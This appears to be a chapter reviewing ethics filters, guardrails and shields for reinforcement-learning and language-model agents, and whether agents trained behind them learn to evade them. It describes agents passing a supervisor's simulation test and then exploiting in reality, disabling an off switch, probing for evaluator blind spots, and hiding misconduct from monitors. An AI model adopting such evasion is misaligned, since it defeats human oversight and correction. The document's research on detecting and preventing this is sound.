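| 0 (no filter) | 162.1 | 162.1 |
| 0.2 | 106.0 | 107.8 |
| 0.4 | 101.8 | 109.3 |
| 0.6 | 99.0 | 109.8 |
| 0.8 | 96.4 | 109.8 |

Total violations fell by more than 50 points whichever way the agents were steered. At α = 0.2, the two directions differed by less than two points, and the agents scored almost the same in the games (19.2 and 19.3). Most of the drop therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent. Because the story branches at every choice, a diverted agent can end up in scenes where it never learned to score, and in these games scoring and violations often go together.

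The classifiers controlled the harms they targeted. Deception was 142 for the unfiltered agent. At α = 0.8, it fell to 71 when the classifiers steered away from deception and rose to 159 when they steered towards it. This is better evidence that the classifiers work than the drop in total violations.

Avoiding one harm can also lead the agent to another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to fall when deception and spying rose, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. In the scene with the wounded man, a classifier that detects only killing steers the agent towards taking his water. That may be an improvement, but counting only killings doesn't measure how large it is.

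### False alarms

The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and 89.6% recall, the share of harmful choices they caught. They still raise many false alarms, because harmful choices are rare. If 10 of 1,000 choices involve a killing, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 11% of the rest will flag 9 killings and 109 harmless choices. Only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

The real figures are similar. The killing classifier had a recall of 94.2% and an F1 score of 0.203. Since F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, these figures imply that about 11% of its alarms were correct. The share was about 6% for the stealing classifier and about 45% for the physical harm classifier.

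False alarms do less damage in a blend than in a gate, because a blend compares the choices in a scene with each other. If the classifier wrongly gives every choice the same high score, a blend does not put any of them at a disadvantage, whereas a gate would block them all. Ten gates that each wrongly blocked 11% of harmless choices would together block about 69% of them if their errors were independent, though their errors would probably overlap, which would lower the total.

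Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider overcautious play low-risk in a game, but they suggest that other applications might need different thresholds. A filter that stopped most harmless actions would be useless for an agent that books medical appointments, for example, so 89.6% recall alone is not enough evidence that these classifiers would work well as filters.

### Why training with a conscience kept more points

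The agent trained with an artificial conscience had a violation score of 105.7 and kept 27.65 points. The frozen agent with α = 0.2 had almost the same violation score, 106.0, but kept only 19.2 points, so this comparison favours training.

A likely reason is that training with the conscience let the agent find other ways to score. The conscience marked down harmful choices throughout the 50,000 training steps, so the agent tried more harmless ones and learned which still led to points. The frozen agent's Q-values, like those of the frozen Pac-Man agent, don't reflect the filter, and when the classifier diverts the agent, it has to choose in scenes it may seldom have visited.

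Timing isn't the only difference between the trained conscience and the blend. The conscience used another classifier, covered several kinds of harm at once and marked down choices only above a threshold, while the blend affected every choice. The blend itself seems to reduce points substantially. Adding it to the conscience-trained agent at α = 0.2 cut points from 27.65 to 18.3, but cut the violation score only from 105.7 to 104.0.

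Mujtaba and colleagues did not test a strict gate on a frozen agent. With a strict gate, the agent takes its highest-valued choice among those the classifier allows. This might preserve more of the agent's score than the blend does, because the agent's own values would still decide between harmless choices. In Jiminy Cricket, a near-total ban based on the true labels barely reduced the agent's progress, but that agent had trained with the ban in place.

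However, blending needs no retraining, and it can reduce individual harms more than conscience training does. The blended agent that was steered away from killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the conscience-trained agent.

A simple prompt did about as well as strong blending on total violations and points. Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, scored 97.0 for violations and 12.4 points when prompted to play as a good and moral person. The frozen agent with strong blending (α = 0.8) scored 96.4 for violations and 13.0 points.

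### A judge for agents that use a computer

Many agents now in use are language models that act through software. Reward was only part of their training, but they count as frozen agents here because developers usually add filters after training. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested filters on a model that operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing.

The researchers started with ordinary tasks, such as clearing the YouTube entries from a browser's history, and added a hazard to the computer without changing the instruction. In this example, the hazard was history entries from other sites that the user would want to keep. Deleting the whole history would complete the task but destroy those entries. Every task had a safe solution, and the agent could already do the version without the hazard, so a failure indicates carelessness more than lack of skill.

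The filter, or guardrail, was another language model. Before each action, it received the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labelled the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocked an action, it sent its reasons to the agent, which could propose up to two alternatives. If the guardrail blocked those too, the task ended.

The researchers first tested several guardrails on 324 separate actions that people had labelled. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% correctly. Its precision and F1 scores imply that it let through about 10% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked about 4% of the acceptable ones.

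The guardrail did much worse on the 58 actions that came from the tasks with hazards, labelling only half of them correctly. Approving every action would have been right 53% of the time, because 31 of the 58 were acceptable. The guardrail was better at recognising unsafe actions that the researchers had prompted a model to invent, and it labelled 83.8% of the actions from that source correctly.

The researchers then put this guardrail in front of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran all 45 tasks:

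| Outcome | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 |

Of the 17 runs that were unsafe without the guardrail, it made one safe and stopped another. It also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Differences this small could be due to chance, but a guardrail that caught most unsafe actions should have changed far more than two of the unsafe runs.

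Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the hazards that mislead the agent are also hard for the guardrail to recognise. Both models work from the same screen, and when the task is to delete history, a click on "delete" looks like progress. The click is harmful if the selection includes entries that should stay, and both models may fail to notice those entries.

We also can't predict how well a guardrail will do on one benchmark from its score on another. DeAction, a guardrail built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers published with it. On the separate actions in OSGuard, its accuracy was 58%, and it recognised only 21% of the unsafe ones. These tests used models from 2025. Newer models may judge actions better, though the agents they check will also have changed.

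### Exact checks on what the agent may do

Code can check some requirements without a judge. For example, an airline's agent must not cancel another customer's ticket, and a few lines of code can compare the name on the ticket with the customer's name. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails and test them on agents that handle airline bookings, control car functions and manage medical records.

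The agent's prompt contained the full set of rules in every condition. The researchers first set the guardrails to record violations without blocking anything, to find out how often the agents broke the rules. They then ran the agents again with blocking switched on.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without blocking | Task success, without → with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
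| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured |

The medical agent broke rules more often when it had two general-purpose web-request tools instead of a specific tool for each function. With the general-purpose tools, it broke a rule in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of runs with manipulative users.

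With blocking on, the violation rate is zero by design for every set of tasks, because the guardrails reject exactly the tool calls that count as violations. Hong and colleagues did not measure this rate. It covers only rules that the researchers could express in code, and it depends on that code being correct.

Task success was higher with blocking than without it in every comparison, so there was no sign that blocking made the agents less useful. The improvement was statistically significant for the in-car assistant and for the medical agent with specific tools, but not for the airline agents. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the test could have missed a small loss or gain.

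Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the error message that comes with a block. An agent that tries to cancel the wrong ticket learns which rule the call would have broken, and can then look for the right ticket. Without the check, it would have cancelled the wrong one. The guardrail in OSGuard also gave reasons, but a reason can help only when the guardrail detects the problem.

Exact checks don't suit every requirement. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74% of the rules they examined, usually with simple checks. The rest included requirements on tone, bans on unsupported claims and rules that need common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it", and code can't reliably decide what counts as asking.

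Ethical norms may fit this approach less well than company rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 61% stated no requirements for the agent. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything unsafe, without defining "unsafe". An exact check can enforce a moral requirement that depends on a recorded fact, such as whether a patient has authorised access to her records, but it can't enforce a ban on cruelty until someone specifies which recorded facts make an action cruel.

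### What a frozen agent cannot reveal

A filter's good results on a frozen agent apply only to that combination of filter and agent. In the airline tests, GPT-5 had the rules in its prompt but still broke at least one of them in 20% of runs when nothing blocked its tool calls. Blocking the calls doesn't retrain the model, so GPT-5 would probably keep breaking the rules if a company connected it to a tool without the checks.

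Language-model agents fall between frozen and learning agents. Their weights stay the same, but within a single task they can read the reason for a block and try something else. A retry can pass an exact check only by complying with the rule, but it may pass a fallible judge because the judge makes a mistake. If each harmful proposal had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an agent with three attempts would get one through 27% of the time. OSGuard reduces this risk by allowing only three proposals, but that limit also stopped a task the agent would have completed safely.

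The most important omission concerns agents that learn over many tasks. If an evaluator recognises 90 of 100 kinds of harmful action, a frozen agent that proposes all 100 equally often will get 10% of its harmful proposals through, and a test on that agent will show a 10% miss rate. If an agent trained with the filter in place learned to propose only the 10 kinds that the evaluator misses, all of its harmful proposals would get through. The evaluator would be as accurate as before, and the test on the frozen agent would not have revealed the problem.

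## Does an agent trained behind a filter learn to avoid it?

Whether an agent learns to avoid its filter depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms produce agents that find ways past the filter, while others produce agents that act as if it did not exist. The second kind of agent never learns to exploit the filter's errors, but it keeps proposing harmful actions and may earn much less reward.

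### Interrupting a robot while it learns

Research on this question began with human operators who press a stop button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5. Because this is less than 0.6, a robot that learns from these averages will stay inside and sort, although the designer wanted it to fetch boxes.

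Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during learning, it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with another policy, such as standing still:

$$\pi^{\text{exec}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here I(s) is the probability that state s triggers an interruption, and θ sets an upper limit on that probability.

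Q-learning is already safely interruptible. Its update uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the operator lets the robot take it. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the next action a′ that the robot really takes:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

If the operator shuts the robot down outside, a′ is the shutdown, and its low value lowers the value of going outside. The fix is a small change to the update, which draws a′ from the robot's own policy even when the operator has imposed a different action. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether developers can easily do the same for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly.

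They assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, so an agent that disregards interruptions learns the right task. This assumption is a problem for ethics filters, because designers add a filter when the reward function omits some harms. An agent that disregards the filter learns to propose actions that cause those harms.

The proof for Q-learning also requires interruptions to fail occasionally, because the agent has to keep trying every action. One schedule that works sets the probability that an interruption takes effect to θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps θ is about 0.93, so a filter on this schedule would still let through about 7% of the actions it should block.

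### Two ways past a filter

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the theory from interruptions to any mechanism that changes an agent's actions. Their modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with one extra function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a reaches the world in state s when the agent's policy is π. A simple gate removes the forbidden actions and rescales the rest:

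$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Z is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between A (harmful, reward 10), B (acceptable, reward 8) and C (the fallback, reward 0). If its policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a gate that forbids A makes Z equal to 0.3, so the probability of B rises to 2/3 and that of C to 1/3.

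P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere or inspects its neural network before letting it act. A filtered MDP can't represent such a supervisor, because there the executed action depends only on the state and the proposed action.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that a learning algorithm can have. An *adversarial state incentive* favours policies that lead to situations where the filter restricts the agent less. The parcel robot might cross at dusk, when the evaluator tends to miss people, or disable the filter before setting out. An *adversarial policy incentive* favours policies that pass inspection at the current step. The robot might shove pedestrians with its side if the evaluator recognises only head-on pushes, or its network might develop internal patterns that look harmless to an inspector.

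Adversarial behaviour towards the filter is not necessarily bad. When the filter blocks action A and the agent proposes B instead, the agent is choosing an action that passes inspection, as the designer hoped. The same incentive produces compliance when the evaluator judges actions correctly, but evasion when it doesn't.

### Which algorithms respond

Whether an algorithm has these incentives depends on the equation it tries to satisfy. In an ordinary MDP, the equations that Langlois and Everitt compare all lead to the same best policy. Once something changes the agent's actions, they can come apart:

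| Algorithm | What it optimises | Filter at the current step | Filter at later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | The return observed in practice | Accounts for it | Accounts for it |
| Q-learning | The best return if every chosen action went through | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | The value of the policy as proposed | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | The value of the policy as executed | Ignores it | Accounts for it |

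Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and move towards those with the highest total reward. They use no other information, so any change that raises the total counts as an improvement, including one that gets a harmful action past the filter. Langlois and Everitt call this objective "reward maximisation", and it gives the agent both incentives.

Q-learning's values settle where they satisfy the Bellman equation

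$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

If a is the executed action, this equation doesn't include the filter, so the values are the same as in the task without a filter. Virtual Sarsa, which includes Orseau and Armstrong's fix, ends up with the same values. Empirical Sarsa, which lacks the fix, uses the next executed action in its update, so a block lowers the value of the steps that led to it. But it still compares the currently available actions as if the filter would let any of them through.

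Suppose an agent can choose between two rooms. The left room offers actions A, B and C, and the filter replaces A with C. The right room offers one harmless action worth 7. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that each algorithm has learned A's reward of 10 from occasional lapses of the filter. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value the left room at 10, so they go there, propose A and receive C's reward of 0. Empirical Sarsa would also propose A in the left room, but it has learned that this earns 0 and values the room accordingly, so it goes right and earns 7. The reward-maximising policy is to go left and propose B, which earns 8.

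The result for Q-learning holds only if the algorithm records the executed action rather than the proposed one. The parcel robot learns to prefer crossing at dusk only if it records its proposals. If it records executed actions, a push has the same value at any hour, so the evaluator's poor performance at dusk doesn't affect what the robot learns.

The convergence proof also requires the agent to carry out every action again and again. A strict gate that blocks A from the start of training prevents this, so A keeps its initial value. If that value is high, the agent proposes A forever, and if it is low, the agent seems well behaved, but only because the arbitrary initial value was low.

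### A supervisor that tests the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt built a small task to show the differences. The agent first chooses whether to work in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It then either completes the task as intended or exploits a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Stopping early carries a 3-point penalty.

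If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to stop, and the agent receives a reward of −3. Otherwise the agent can do what it likes.

The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, for ten million steps per run, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column allows for the 10% chance of ending up in the other setting. The intended policy is included for comparison:

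| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, stopped | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

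Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, though they needed far more training data than the other algorithms. The policy gives up one point in the simulation to gain one in reality, where the agent spends most of its time. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates while weak or under observation and stops once it is safe to do so. The search produced this behaviour without needing a plan to deceive. It kept the policies with the highest total reward, which were the ones that passed the test and then exploited the flaw.

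Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa got worse with training. They started with the intended policy only because of how the program broke ties, then learned that exploiting in reality is worth 3, which would be correct without the supervisor. They estimate that choosing reality is worth 2.8 on average, but the actual return is −2.6.

Langlois and Everitt nevertheless consider these arguably the most preferable agents. Each forced stop shows the supervisor that the reward function favours the exploit, so the designer can find and correct the flaw. The agent trained with evolution strategies passes every test, earns a high score and gives the supervisor no such warning. A falling rate of blocks during training can therefore mean either that the agent has stopped proposing harmful actions or that it has learned which ones get through.

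The exploit also depends on the agent being able to tell simulation from reality. If the two looked the same, a deterministic policy would do the same thing in both. Completing the task would then average 1.8, while exploiting would average 0.6 at best, so maximising reward would favour the intended policy. With realistic tests, the supervisor could use a reward-maximising algorithm without teaching the agent this exploit.

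### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt used two grid worlds adapted from earlier safety research to show that ignoring the filter has a drawback. In one, a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent at a certain square, unless the agent has first pressed a button that disables the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

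In the other grid world, the agent passes a bottle of whisky. Drinking it gives a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. This time Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did worse. They drank the whisky because they also ignored its effect on their later actions. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action the agent records in each. If the agent records the executed action when a supervisor steps in, it has no reason to disable the switch. If it records its intended action when it is drunk, it treats the drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to stay sober. The designer must recognise in advance which changes to its actions the agent should learn about. The method also works only when the change depends on what the agent proposes in the present state, so it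 doesn't work for the supervisor who tests the policy in simulation.

### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods raise or lower the probability of each action directly. Developers use them widely for robots and language models, so it matters whether they respond to a filter. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic version, in one small extra experiment. They report that it behaves differently from the other algorithms, but leave a precise account to future work.

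The main case is easy to derive. With φ(s, a) again standing for the executed action, the expected return in a task with a single step is

$$J = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\; r(s,\varphi(s,a))$$

To raise J, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy increases J fastest:

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\; r(s,\varphi(s,a))\; \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

This is the REINFORCE update with the observed reward credited to the *proposed* action. An algorithm that uses it therefore moves the policy towards a higher return in the filtered task, where the filter is part of the environment, so both incentives apply. The same holds over many steps, because the filter affects later states and rewards through the executed actions.

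Suppose the agent proposes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter replaces A with C. The three proposals earn 0, 8 and 0, an average of 2.4. Only B earns more than the average, so its probability rises and the others fall. If the evaluator starts to miss A reliably, proposing A earns 10, and the same update moves the agent back towards A.

Most practical versions credit the reward to the action the agent proposed, even when the filter replaced it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues state that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data that their current policy generates, must store the proposed action. One such algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy-gradient method they used for their drone.

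The derivation assumes that the filter's decision depends only on the state and the proposal. In the simulation task, the reward in reality also depends on what the policy does in the supervisor's test, and REINFORCE gives no credit to an action that only the supervisor simulated. A REINFORCE agent would probably learn to exploit in simulation, where the reward for doing so is 1 instead of 0, and then to stay out of reality, like Empirical Sarsa. If the developers counted the supervisor's tests as part of each training episode, the update would follow the full return again, and the agent could learn to behave well in tests and exploit in reality.

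Designers can also build the filter into the policy instead of treating it as part of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. It proves that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both. Building the filter into the policy therefore doesn't by itself stop the agent from gaining from the filter's errors, because the algorithm still searches for the executed actions with the highest return.

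A filter changes how easily the agent learns. Suppose it lets a car steer at most 10 degrees towards a wall. Proposals of 12 and 40 degrees both become 10 degrees and earn the same return, so the agent gets no information about which was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the filter is part of the policy, the learning signal in the blocked direction disappears completely, whereas if it is part of the environment, the agent's learned estimate of each action's value can partly make up for the missing information. In their experiments, aliasing hurt the version with the filter in the policy more, but with suitable corrections that version matched or beat the other in a range of environments.

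### Perfect filters leave no gap

These incentives are consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem that the best policy behind a perfect filter earns as much as the best safe policy. Both results concern the return in the filtered task. A perfect filter turns every proposed action into a safe one, so an algorithm that searches for ways past it finds only safe ways to earn reward. An agent that steers away from a room where the filter blocks the best action is then planning well.

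The theorem assumes that the filter never changes. This assumption fails if the agent can disable an off switch, unless the filter blocks every attempt to do so.

With a fallible filter, the value of trying a harmful action depends on the fallback. Suppose the evaluator misses A at random with probability m. If the fallback is C, proposing A earns 10m on average, which beats the 8 from B only if the evaluator misses more than 80% of the time. If the fallback is B, proposing A earns

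$$10m + 8(1-m) = 8 + 2m$$

This is more than 8 whenever the miss rate is above zero. When an attempt fails, the agent still gets the best permitted action, so it loses nothing by trying. A helpful fallback preserves more of the agent's performance, but it also removes the main deterrent to repeated attempts. In an experiment using the video game *Road Runner*, an agent learned to defeat a trained blocker.

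### Penalties for blocked attempts

A designer can restore the deterrent by deducting p points for each blocked proposal. With B as the fallback, proposing A then earns 10m + (8 − p)(1 − m), which is less than 8 only if

$$p > \frac{2m}{1-m}$$

With a miss rate of 10%, the penalty has to exceed about 0.22 for the agent to propose B. A penalty of 0.1, which breaks the tie behind a perfect filter, isn't enough because proposing A would still average 8.11. A penalty of 0.3 lowers that average to 7.93, so the agent proposes B.

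This calculation works only for random misses. If the evaluator always misses A at dusk, the agent receives no penalty then and earns the full 10. Raising the penalty makes A less attractive at noon but not at dusk, which can strengthen the incentive to wait for dusk. Penalties also apply to false alarms, so the agent learns to avoid acceptable actions that resemble harmful ones.

Penalising blocks has a clear advantage over penalising harm because, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out, a correction shows that an action was unsafe before any violation occurs. Drones that trained without the filter broke a limit in at least 67% of training steps, even when each violation carried a penalty. With the filter, safe starting positions and a penalty for corrections, the figure was about 0.2%.

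The penalty can be fixed or can grow with the size of the correction. In the steering example, a penalty based on distance would be much larger for the 40-degree proposal than for the 12-degree one, which would give the agent the information that aliasing removes. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier results in which agents with such proportional penalties often did better than agents with fixed penalties or none. Distance is easy to measure for steering angles, but it is much less clear how far a lie is from the nearest honest answer, so ethics filters will often have to use a fixed penalty or rely on someone's judgement of severity.

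### Dependence on the filter

An agent can also come to rely on the filter to correct it. The drone that flew well with its filter and badly without it had trained with a moderate penalty. With a tenth of that penalty, the drone depended on the filter even more, averaging a return of 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it. With a hundred times the moderate penalty, it averaged about 202 either way. Large penalties therefore reduced dependence but lowered the return with the filter by about 12 points out of a possible 250, less than the spread between flights.

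With the penalty in between, ten times the moderate one, the agent averaged the same with and without the filter, but the spread was 14 points with the filter and 50 without it. So even when the averages match, some flights can go much worse once the filter is removed.

With a pre-shield, the agent never attempts a blocked action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that calculates the risk of every action in every state before training and hides the risky actions from the agent. In a grid world with lava, agents with this shield earned high rewards early and committed few violations, while an agent without it reached a reasonable reward but committed violations throughout training.

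An agent trained behind a shield that hides some actions can't propose those actions, but it can still learn to steer towards states where the shield hides fewer actions. It also gets no experience of the hidden actions, so training doesn't teach it to avoid them if someone removes the shield.

Removing a shield gradually can help an agent perform well without it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), researchers trained an agent with a shield, then either switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes or slowly reduced the probability that it applied. The agent kept most of its performance because the shield had already helped it find a reward that was hard to discover by chance. With gradual removal, it performed about as well as an agent that kept its shield. It committed some violations, but considerably fewer than an agent that had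 never had a shield.

This is encouraging for tasks where the dangerous action also interferes with the goal, as driving into a wall does, but less so for ethics filters, which exist because some harmful actions earn more reward than acceptable ones. As the filter fades, an agent that is still learning will learn that A gives a reward of 10. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalise the harm in the reward function before removing the filter, and would then no longer be relying on the filter to keep the agent's conduct acceptable.

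### Keeping verdicts out of training

Even without a penalty for blocked proposals, the evaluator's verdicts still affect training if the algorithm credits rewards to the actions the agent proposed. A block changes what happens next, so the algorithm learns from it through the ordinary reward.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix this by deleting blocked attempts from the training data is likely to introduce another bias. In the three-action example, suppose the evaluator misses A 10% of the time and the developers delete every blocked round. A then earns 10 and B earns 8 in the remaining data, so the agent learns to propose A from the cases in which the evaluator failed.

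Recording executed actions with an algorithm such as Q-learning comes closer to separating training from the filter, but the filter still influences which actions the agent experiences. The separation is most complete when an evaluator only observes, without blocking actions or affecting the reward. Developers can then look at its verdicts, and training won't have selected for behaviour that escapes them. But they have to accept any harm the agent does in the meantime, which is reasonable in a simulation but not on a real bridge.

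The same issue arises for language models with monitors that check both what a model writes and what it does. Researchers have found that training a model against such a monitor can teach it to hide misconduct rather than stop it. As of September 2026, OpenAI keeps a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, hidden from the automated graders that score the model in training. The graders therefore cannot penalise a harmful plan that appears only in the reasoning, so developers have to catch it by other means.

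## Can a fallible filter withstand a strong search for reward?

The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that its filter misses. This can happen even if the agent isn't looking for the filter's errors. If harmful plans also earn the most reward, the agent will choose one that the filter missed.

### One miss among ten thousand plans

Suppose an agent draws plans at random, the filter removes those it classifies as harmful, and the agent carries out the best-paid plan that remains. One plan in 100 is harmful, every harmful plan earns more than every acceptable one, and the filter misses 1% of the harmful plans. Each plan then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of being harmful and getting through. With N independent plans, the probability that at least one does so is

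$$P = 1-(1-0.0001)^N$$

| Plans considered | Filter misses 1% of harmful plans | Filter misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

P is also the probability that the agent does harm, because any harmful plan that passes the filter has the highest reward of the plans left. With the same filter, an agent that picked at random from the remaining plans would do harm in only about one in 10,000 decisions. Making the filter ten times better cancels out a tenfold increase in search.

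This result depends on harmful plans yielding higher rewards than acceptable ones. If both had the same spread of rewards, the highest-reward plan that passed the filter would be harmful about once in 10,000 decisions, however many plans the agent considered.

The table's estimate also depends on the misses being independent. Suppose instead that the evaluator misses every harmful plan at dusk, when 1% of decisions are made, and none at other times. The average risk per decision then can't exceed 1%, even if the agent searches a million plans. A frozen agent would therefore be less dangerous than the table suggests. But training is also a search, and its attempts build on each other, so an agent trained behind the filter could learn to wait for dusk if its algorithm responds to the filter.

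### Maximising a score or passing a gate

An agent that tries to get the highest possible score from the evaluator has a different relationship to its errors. Write the evaluator's score for a plan a as

$$e(a) = m(a) + \varepsilon(a)$$

where m is the plan's true moral value and ε is the evaluator's error. Whoever picks the plan with the highest e tends to pick one with a large positive ε, and this tendency grows with the number of plans. Statisticians call it the optimiser's curse.

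A gate only checks whether e is above a threshold, and the agent then maximises the task reward. Here are four invented plans for the parcel robot, with a threshold of 0:

| Plan | Task reward | True value m | Error ε | Evaluator's score e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a pedestrian aside | 10 | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| Nudge people along with the parcel | 9 | −4 | +5 | 1 |
| Wait for the bridge to clear | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
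| Block the bridge while displaying a safety sign | 0 | −1 | +9 | 8 |

An agent that maximises the evaluator's score blocks the bridge, because the evaluator's error is largest for that plan. The gated agent ignores that plan because it brings no reward. Instead, it nudges people along. The evaluator's error is smaller for this plan, but the plan still passes the gate and brings more reward than waiting. If the evaluator scored the nudge correctly, the gated agent would wait, while the score maximiser would still block the bridge.

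Some alignment researchers argue against building any agent whose goal is to have its plans rated highly, because such an agent is by design searching for plans that fool the evaluator. A more accurate evaluator only changes which errors the agent has to find. An agent that cared about people's safety for its own sake would have no reason to look for those errors, although it could still make mistakes about what is safe. The argument is about what the agent is trying to achieve, so it does not apply to someone who compares three plans and picks the one that seems best, or to a developer who uses ratings as a training signal.

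Most of this argument doesn't apply to an agent that is only gated, because a higher score gains it nothing once a plan has passed. But the same researchers also object to any scheme in which an evaluator must judge every plan that a strong search can produce, and a gate must judge all the high-reward plans correctly. That is feasible when the robot has four possible moves and an auditor can check each one, but much less feasible when the agent writes plans several paragraphs long.

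Critics reply that the proposed alternative could also fail, because training might instil unintended values, and that a fair comparison has to weigh both risks. The alternative would also mean building a different agent instead of a reward-maximising one.

A filter can itself maximise a score. ReGuard, the recovery filter described earlier, executes the action with the highest estimated safety when it rejects a proposal. This choice therefore tends to favour actions whose safety ReGuard overestimates, and a larger set of possible actions would make the problem worse.

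### The nearest unblocked strategy

The nudge is an example of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a nearest unblocked strategy. If a designer rules out an agent's top-ranked plan, its next-best plan may be a very similar one just outside the prohibition. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates this with an imaginary AI system whose goal is to make people happy. The system plans to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine. As the programmers add more penalties, it moves on to a new drug, then to paying people to administer heroin, and then to an advertising campaign that persuades people to take heroin voluntarily. Each time the system becomes more capable, it finds options that the existing penalties don't cover.

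The article describes penalties in the agent's goal, but a gate creates the same situation. A frozen agent with the next-best rule doesn't even have to learn anything, because its second choice may well be very similar to the plan the evaluator blocked.

The problem arises only under three conditions. The agent must choose plans by what they achieve, so that a similar plan can serve the same purpose. The range of possible plans must be too varied for the designer to describe every relevant plan that resembles the forbidden one. And the agent must lack a complete specification of what the designer values. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square is equivalent to it. The Pac-Man maze was close to this case, since prohibiting four more positions stopped the remaining violations.

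What the filter judges also affects how close the unblocked plan is to the blocked one. A rule against "pushing with the front of the robot" still allows side pushes. A consequence engine that predicts whether anyone will end up in the water blocks both, provided its predictions are correct. The only harmful plans left to the agent are then those whose harm the simulation fails to predict. There may be fewer of these, but they are harder for the designer to list.

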